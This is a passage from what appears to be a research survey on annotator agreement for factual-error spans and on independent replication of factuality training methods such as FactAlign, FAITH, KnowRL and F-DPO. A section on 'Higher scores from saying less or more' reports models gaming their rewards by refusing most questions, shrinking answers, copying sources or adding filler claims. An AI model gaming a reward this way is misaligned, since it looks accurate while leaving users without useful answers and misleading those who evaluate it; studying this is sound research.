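Partial-credit F1 treats one annotator's marks as the reference. It combines the share of each reference span that the other annotator also marked with the share of the other annotator's marked text that matches the reference. All seven results describe the same two annotations, so an agreement figure means little unless its measure and unit are given.

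### Agreement on verdicts

People agree only moderately on which of two answers is better. When all four of CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators judged the same 100 pairs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 74% if the two options are equally common. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured 77% to 80% agreement among three doctoral students who compared Chinese answers, and they give 60% to 75% as the usual range in earlier work.

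Agreement on whether a claim is supported tends to be higher. Min and colleagues had two people check a tenth of their data. They report only raw agreement, but readers can estimate kappa from the frequencies of the three labels ("supported", "not supported" and "irrelevant").

| Biographies by | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 96% | 39% | 0.93 |
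| ChatGPT | 90% | 45% | 0.82 |
| PerplexityAI | 88% | 55% | 0.73 |

The three systems differ more in kappa than in raw agreement, because most of PerplexityAI's claims were supported, which raised chance agreement. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found a kappa of 0.77 for claims in biographies, within the same range. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, which used the same three labels, raw agreement was lower, between 74% and 85%.

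Wu and colleagues also found that annotators agree more on specific errors than on which answer is better, which they attribute to the errors being defined more concretely. Two workers agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. About 32% of the sentences used to train their factuality model contained one, and at that rate the kappa would be roughly 0.8.

More careful annotators would remove only some of the remaining disagreement. Min and colleagues sorted their disputed claims by cause and attributed 21% to annotation mistakes, while around 70% were debatable. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title and links him to the metal detector, but someone else had invented such a device decades earlier. Annotators could therefore reasonably disagree on whether to accept the claim that he was an inventor.

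Using several annotators improves accuracy but raises the cost of each usable label. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), individual annotators labelled sentences with about 77% accuracy after two rounds of training, and accuracy was 89% where two of them agreed. If there were only two possible labels and mistakes were independent, two such annotators would agree on 65% of sentences and be correct on about 92% of those. Keeping only agreed labels would then take about three annotations per label kept. The measured 89% is slightly below 92%, which suggests that annotators share some of their mistakes.

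High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because annotators can make the same mistakes. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that language-model annotators with search tools matched the correct labels for long factual answers more often than human annotators did. It also cites evidence that confident wording can distort people's judgment of how many errors an answer contains, so two people could agree because the same tone misled them both. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on about 90% to 96% of comparisons, more often than people did, but they may share the same biases.

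### Agreement on which words are wrong

Published figures for marked spans look more consistent than they are.

| Source | What annotators judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | whether an answer has an error | raw agreement | 91.8% |
| RAGTruth | which spans are wrong | raw agreement | 78.8% |
| PsiloQA | which characters are wrong | span overlap | 76.8% |
| FaithBench | the worst error in a summary | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.58–0.75 |
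| CH-Wang and colleagues, 2025 | exact disliked spans | agreement | negligible |

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 18,000 answers and summaries that language models wrote from supplied text. Two annotators marked the unsupported words in each one, with a third review where they differed considerably. They agreed on whether an answer contained an error 91.8% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83, since about 43% of the answers contained one. Agreement on which words were unsupported was 13 points lower, which is evidence that people who agree an answer is wrong may still disagree about where the error is.

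RAGTruth's 78.8% and PsiloQA's 76.8% are not comparable, because the first is a rate of consistent annotation and the second is an overlap in characters. PsiloQA's task was also easier. Rykov and colleagues measured agreement among three annotators on 100 English answers to single factual questions. Most answers in the dataset contain one marked span of fewer than five words, which leaves little room to disagree about boundaries. GPT-4o's marks overlapped by 71.0% with the text that at least one annotator had marked. With only 100 answers, the difference between 71.0% and 76.8% could be due to chance.

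*RAGBench* (2024) reports higher agreement on spans than on whole answers, the opposite of RAGTruth. In one test set, GPT-4 agreed with human judgments on 95% of spans and 93% of answers. A likely reason is that the spans were whole sentences, so there were no boundaries to dispute. An answer counted as supported only if all its sentences were, so one disputed sentence could change the label for the whole answer.

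The hardest cases are the 660 summaries in *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used source texts whose summaries had divided automatic detectors. Most of the 11 annotators were specialists. Alpha was 0.75 when the comparison included only clearly faithful and clearly bad summaries. It fell to 0.68 when harmless additions counted as faithful, and to 0.58 with a third category for questionable cases. Each summary was rated by its worst marked span, so these scores don't measure agreement on which words to mark. They were also calculated after a round of discussion, and when annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

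Even clear instructions to mark as little as possible don't make annotators agree on span boundaries. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark the smallest spans that would have to change to make a response faithful to its source. Three annotators labelled each response after a pilot and a revision of the guidelines. Fleiss' kappa for whether a response contained any error was only 0.39 for news summaries, 0.50 for dialogue and 0.55 for restaurant descriptions. The annotators also still differed considerably on exact boundaries.

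The researchers then had another professional annotator mark the test responses and used partial-credit F1 to score these marks against the majority vote of the first three. They also scored a baseline that randomly labelled text at the rate that worked best.

| Text | Professional annotator | Random marking |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Dialogue | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.56 | 0.13 |

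Dialogue has the highest overlap score, 0.84, but marking at random gives almost the same score. The 0.56 for restaurant descriptions is stronger evidence that the annotators were locating the same errors. Overlap scores therefore need a chance baseline, as raw agreement does.

Annotators for RAGTruth and FaithBench judged whether text was faithful to its source, not whether it was true, so a true statement that the source doesn't mention could count as an error. RAGTruth has a separate tag for such statements. Anyone using its spans for factuality training should remove the ones with this tag, because training on them would penalize true statements.

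### Disagreements that affect a mask

Disagreements about span boundaries don't affect a sentence mask if both spans are in the same sentence. Both annotators of the Curie answer would label that sentence bad. Wu and colleagues chose the sentence as their unit for factual errors because their workers seldom marked exactly the same span but usually agreed on the sentence. Disagreements can still affect the mask when an error spans two sentences. If an answer gives two different birth years and the source gives neither, annotators looking for a single error might mark different sentences.

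For a token mask, the same boundary disagreement determines whether one word or six get the penalty. A majority vote among three annotators could settle it. If the third annotator marked "Prize in Literature", the vote would select those three words. Using only the words that all three marked would be more cautious and would select "Literature" alone. That seems better for training, since Li and colleagues found in experiments with BALTO that penalizing true text did more harm than overlooking errors. Words that only some annotators marked could then be left out of the loss.

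When annotators disagree about a claim, the disagreement can affect the label for the whole sentence under a sentence mask, but only the words of that claim under a token mask. Most such disagreements in Min and colleagues' data were over genuinely debatable cases, so leaving the disputed claims out of training makes more sense than paying another annotator to judge them.

Annotators' omissions damage both kinds of mask. CH-Wang and colleagues defend the negligible agreement on their spans on the grounds that annotators didn't have to mark everything, so an annotator who left a passage unmarked might still have accepted someone else's criticism of it. This defence is fair for their own method, because it rewrites the marked text and draws no conclusion about the rest. But a mask treats unmarked text as correct, so an overlooked error in a chosen answer stays in the loss and becomes more probable.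 Masks need a verdict on every sentence or claim, so the annotation that takes only 36 extra seconds per pair is unsuitable for them.

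## Whether the reported gains hold up under independent testing

Nearly all the gains described so far come from tests that developers ran on their own methods, choosing the base model, the test questions and the checker themselves. The main exception is the work of Amatya and colleagues, who rebuilt five factuality methods published by other groups. Only one of the five, FactAlign, assigns credit to single sentences.

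### Five methods rebuilt

FLAME and FactAlign train on stored answers, while FactGRPO, KnowRL and FAITH use online reinforcement learning. FactGRPO, Amatya and colleagues' name for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, rewards supported claims in long answers. KnowRL rewards a reasoning model for correct short answers, for admitting ignorance, and for supported claims in its reasoning. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, adds the estimate to the prompt, and adjusts the reward to match.

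The researchers first rebuilt each method in its original setup, using released code, data and models where these existed. They could not fully reproduce any of the five, partly because the releases were incomplete or inconsistent. FLAME came without code, and KnowRL's released settings had a learning rate ten times the one in its paper. The researchers wrote to all five groups about such discrepancies, but only the FAITH group had replied by publication.

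They then trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each of the five methods and compared the results on four datasets. Two datasets contain requests for long answers. One has 495 requests for biographies, and the other, Alpaca-Fact, has 253 general instructions that call for facts. VERISCORE extracted the claims from these answers and checked each against ten web search results. The other two datasets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, contain short questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

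### FactAlign's released model and two retrained ones

On 190 LongFact questions, FactAlign's released Llama-3 model scored 2.68 points higher on F1@100 than its base model, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.28 to 4.15. Supported claims rose by 6%, from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer, and unsupported claims fell by 19%, from 14.7 to 12.0. The F1@100 gain was similar, at 3.13 points, when the checker used Wikipedia instead of web search.

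Precision rose 5.5 points, from 67.5% to 73.0%, which is close to the 6.6-point gain Huang and Chen reported for the same model. The gain in F1@100 looks small partly because the answers had only about 46 claims, compared with more than 120 in the original tests. Even if the evidence supported all 46, F1@100 could not exceed 63.

When Amatya and colleagues scored a single model twice on 64 questions, its F1@100 differed by 1.5 points. To keep this variation from obscuring the small difference between the trained and untrained models, they scored both together, with the same judge session and retriever. Their absolute scores can't be compared with the published ones, because a newer version of the LongFact questions shifted scores by about 19 points for identical models.

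Retraining was less successful. A Gemma-2B model lost 2.64 points after three rounds of training, but the training left out the general preference data that FactAlign's recipe calls for. Huang and Chen's model had also failed without those data, but it failed by repeating itself, whereas in the new run the share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. Answers became shorter, but claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

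On the common benchmark, FactAlign did not beat the untrained model. The table gives percentages, except for the two columns of claim counts.

| Model | Claims per biography | Supported claims per biography | Biography precision | Alpaca-Fact precision | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 61.8 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 62.1 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 59.8 | 43.5 |
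| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 58.2 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 62.4 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 10.1 | 17.0 |

None of FactAlign's differences in this table is statistically significant, though its recall on Alpaca-Fact was significantly lower than the untrained model's. The benchmark could detect fairly small changes. After irrelevant claims were removed, FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies was significantly higher than the untrained model's, by 1.7 points. A gain as large as the released FactAlign model's would probably have been detected too.

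Amatya and colleagues used lighter training than the original papers. They trained only small adapters (sets of added weights), often for fewer steps, and ran each method once. They did not train FactAlign without its sentence loss, and Mask-DPO was not among the five methods they tested. Comparing FactAlign with FLAME doesn't isolate the unit of credit either, because the two use different losses and data. FLAME's supervised stage also used answers from Llama-2-70B, although FLAME's central idea is to train a model on its own answers. The benchmark is a reason to doubt that FactAlign's recipe transfers easily to a newer model, but it can't show whether sentence labels are the cause.

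### How much the scores depend on the scoring

Changing how the checker scored an answer often mattered more than changing the training. Each row below compares two scores for the same answers.

| Change in scoring | Score affected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article instead of web search | untrained model, biography precision | 35.1% | 14.0% |
| Irrelevant claims no longer count | untrained model, Alpaca-Fact precision | 61.8% | 49.1% |
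| $K$ of 29 instead of 5 | untrained model, biography F1@K | 44.2 | 33.1 |
| Answers without claims left out instead of scoring zero | FAITH, Alpaca-Fact precision | 10.1% | 78.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b as judge instead of GPT-4o | untrained model, TruthfulQA accuracy | 41.6% | 46.6% |

The source of evidence also changed the ranking of the methods. FLAME and FactGRPO had lower biography precision than the untrained model when the checker searched the web, but higher precision when it used the person's Wikipedia article. Even two runs of claim extraction produced identical lists for fewer than half of the answers.

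VERISCORE, like most such checkers, counts any claim that the evidence supports, even if the claim is irrelevant. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, FactGRPO's model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. This answer received 0.93 out of 1 for the factuality part of its reward. For every method except FAITH, two fifths of the long answers contained at least one such filler claim. VERISCORE also counted repetitions, such as two nearly identical claims that a woman was a community leader.

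Two of the researchers then checked 300 claims by hand without seeing the checker's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the 261 claims for which both gave a verdict on the web evidence, with a kappa of 0.50. This is lower than the agreement on claims in biographies described earlier. Perhaps this is because the sample was chosen to have equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones, and because the researchers had to decide whether a handful of search results were enough to judge each claim, without looking further.

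Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the checker's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. If those rates held for all the untrained model's biographies, its true precision would be about 57% instead of 35%:

$$0.351 \times 0.97 + 0.649 \times 0.35 \approx 0.57 .$$

This correction is rough, because the rates come from a balanced sample that also included Alpaca-Fact answers, and from claims clear enough for two people to agree on. A comparison between methods can still be valid if such errors affect all methods equally. The errors are more serious in training labels. If a third of the claims a checker marks as unsupported are in fact supported, its labels would teach the model to avoid many true statements. Li and colleagues' experiments with BALTO suggest that wrongly rejecting claims does more harm than wrongly accepting them.

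### Higher scores from saying less or more

FAITH has the highest biography precision in the benchmark because its answers shrank from 274 words to 3. The short reference answers in its supervised stage probably caused the shrinkage, since the model's answers were already that short before reinforcement learning began.

Refusing to answer has a similar effect on accuracy when the score covers only attempted questions. The released KnowRL model reproduced its published gain on SimpleQA, with accuracy rising from 2.0% to 5.7%. But it declined 93% of the 500 questions, compared with 10% before training, and gave two correct answers instead of nine. Its reward helps explain why. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one costs 1, and a refusal earns 1. If the chance of being right is $p$, attempting an answer earns on average

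$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1,$$

so refusing pays better whenever $p$ is below two thirds.

A model can also raise its reward by making more claims at the same precision. The main part of FactGRPO's reward is $S/(1+T)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. At 80% precision, an answer with 5 claims scores 0.67 and one with 20 claims scores 0.76. The extra claims don't have to be about the question, and a separate relevance term adds at most 0.1, too little to discourage filler.

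Pham and colleagues found more extreme cases when they rewarded answers for the share of sentences that the supplied passages support, without a penalty for straying from the original model. Qwen3.5-9B learned to copy the passages, and Llama-3.1-8B learned to write sentences such as "A song was released."

| Model and training | Score that rose | Figure that exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| FAITH on Llama-3.1-8B | biography precision, 35.1% to 37.4% | supported claims per answer, 12.0 to 0.4 |
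| KnowRL, released model | accuracy on attempted questions, 2.0% to 5.7% | correct answers out of 500, 9 to 2 |
| GRPO on Qwen3.5-9B | supported sentences, 87.1% to 98.9% | words per answer, 73.5 to 13.7 |
| GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B | supported sentences, 87.3% to 99.8% | answers containing the expected facts, 35.2% to 0.5% |

Penalizing one of these shortcuts often led to another. A penalty on copying cut the copied share of Qwen3.5-9B's text from 39% to 12%, but the model then declined to answer 65% of the questions. A credible report therefore needs to include the numbers of supported and unsupported claims per answer, precision after removing irrelevant claims, answer length, the refusal rate, and, when the prompt supplies source text, the share of copied words.

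### The case for whole-answer labels

If finer labels bring small and uncertain gains, correcting the labels on whole answers may be a better use of effort. F-DPO (Chaduvula and colleagues) does this for general preference data, in which human or model annotators often rate a confident wrong answer above a plain correct one.

GPT-4o-mini first labels every answer in a collection of about 80,000 pairs as factual or hallucinated. To create more pairs with a clear contrast, a language model rewrites some correct answers to include two or three plausible errors. Answers are then swapped where needed to put the more factual one first, and the resulting training set has 45,000 pairs. A factual answer is preferred to a hallucinated one in 20,000 pairs, both answers are factual in 15,000, and both are hallucinated in 10,000.

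In the 20,000 contrasting pairs, F-DPO also subtracts a constant $\lambda$, the factuality margin, from the gap between the two log-ratios. Chaduvula and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100, so F-DPO keeps training on these pairs long after ordinary DPO would have almost stopped. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight on every token of a contrasting pair starts near its maximum and is still within 1% of it when the log-ratio gap reaches 50. In ordinary DPO, the weight would have fallen below 1% of the maximum by then.

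An ablation on five models separates the two changes. These are averages of the published rates of answers with noticeable errors.

| Training | Without swapping labels | With swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.0% | 16.3% |
| With the factuality margin | 13.1% | 7.9% |

Both changes helped, and the margin helped more. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. But on AlpacaEval's general instructions, the average error rate of all seven models, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, fell only from 3.5% before this training to 3.1% after F-DPO. The low starting rate left little room for improvement.

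None of F-DPO's baselines uses sentence labels, and F-DPO may benefit from finer-grained credit assignment. If an answer and its corrupted version share most of their text, the training signal would come mainly from the planted errors, as in the edited pairs described earlier. Chaduvula and colleagues don't report results without the corrupted answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Binary labels suit short answers better than long ones. If each sentence of a 20-sentence answer has a 95% chance of being correct, 36% of answers are free of errors. At 80% per sentence, the share is about 1%. Both answers in nearly every pair would then be labeled hallucinated, even if one had far fewer errors, and the factuality margin would have no effect. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can't represent partly correct answers.

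A stronger argument for whole-answer scores comes from online training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. This is more lenient than requiring support for every claim, so long answers can still earn the reward. Because the checker reads the whole answer at once instead of extracting claims, training was two to four times as fast as with a claim-based reward.

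They trained Qwen3-8B with this binary reward and with VERISCORE's share of supported claims. The first column below is the average share of incorrect claims on two sets of long answers.

| Training | Incorrect claims | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| DPO on pairs ranked by VERISCORE | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9% |

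The binary reward was slightly better than the claim-based reward for accuracy and much better for general quality. With the claim-based reward, the model drifted towards irrelevant or trivially true statements. With the binary reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in incorrect claims. However, when the penalty for straying from the original model was too low, the model trained with the binary reward wrote very short answers.

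Both rewards score the whole answer and give all its tokens the same advantage, so Chen and colleagues did not test whether rewarding claims separately would work better. Their experiment shows only that counting claims can be a poor way to score an answer.

### A test that changes only the unit of credit

A fair test of finer credit assignment would keep the answers, verdicts and training effort the same and change only which text each verdict affects. For Mask-DPO, researchers would sample the answers and label every sentence once, then use those labels to choose one fixed set of pairs. They would train three models on these pairs, one with ordinary DPO, one with the mask, and one with the random mask suggested earlier, which drops as many sentences from each answer but ignores their verdicts. For FactAlign, the matching control is the version that keeps the sentence loss but gives every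 sentence its answer's label.

Using the same settings for every version may be unfair, because a mask reduces the number of tokens in the loss and so may change the best learning rate. Each version should get the same number of trial runs to find its own settings, on questions kept separate from the final test. The two answers in each preference pair should also be similar in length, so that a model can't lower its loss by learning to write longer or shorter answers. For its DPO baseline, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* limited the length difference to 10% and required a precision gap of more than 10 points.

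The final grading should use a different checker and different evidence from the labelling, with people checking a sample. It also needs enough questions. If the difference between two models' scores on a question has a standard deviation of $s$, then detecting an average difference of $d$ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

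questions. With $s = 20$ points, a difference of 2 points requires 784 questions. The 177 questions in Mask-DPO's main test would reliably detect only differences of about 4 points. Several training runs per version would also be necessary, since more questions don't reduce the variation between runs.

A second version of the test should hold the annotation budget constant instead of the labels. Whole-answer training can use a check that takes less of the budget per answer, as the binary reward does, and so cover more answers. It could therefore outperform sentence-level training in this version even if it does worse in the first.

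Pham and colleagues came closest to the first version, in online training. Their main results include two baselines with the same checker, questions, number of steps and penalty for drift. One gives each answer a single advantage based on its share of supported sentences, and the other gives each sentence its own advantage. Both baselines competed with the researchers' own method, so the researchers had little reason to favour either. The table shows the percentage of unsupported sentences among those the model wrote itself, averaged over five collections of questions and judged by a separate model not used in training.

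| Model | Before training | Credit by answer | Credit by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.65 | 3.92 | 3.09 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.97 | 3.11 | 4.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.87 | 12.47 | 10.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.85 | 16.69 | 14.72 |

Sentence credit did better on three of the four models. When trained with whole-answer credit, the fourth model declined 44% of the questions, compared with 4% under sentence credit, and wrote fewer supported sentences per answer (1.6 against 2.4). The two Llama models got most of their improvement from whole-answer credit, and sentence credit added about two points. Each figure comes from one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

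In the same experiments, Pham and colleagues measured how often whole-answer training would push a sentence the wrong way by computing whole-answer advantages for samples from the untrained models. Excluding copied and empty sentences, it would have pushed down 16% of supported sentences and pushed up 20% of unsupported ones. By their counts, about 24% of all the pushes on these sentences would have gone the wrong way, compared with the 31% estimated earlier in the invented example with four-sentence answers.

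Xie and colleagues compared claim spans with whole sentences while keeping the verdicts fixed, but they used one small model and did not test whole-answer credit. Wen and colleagues compared answer-, sentence- and claim-level rewards derived from the same feedback, and claim-level rewards scored highest on FActScore. The improvement they report for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.638 to 0.668, equals the difference between the untrained model and their full method, so it doesn't measure how much the finer-grained rewards added.

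No published study appears to have run the full test on stored preference pairs. The closest is Gu and colleagues' comparison of Mask-DPO with ordinary DPO, but it has no random mask, and no outside group has repeated it.
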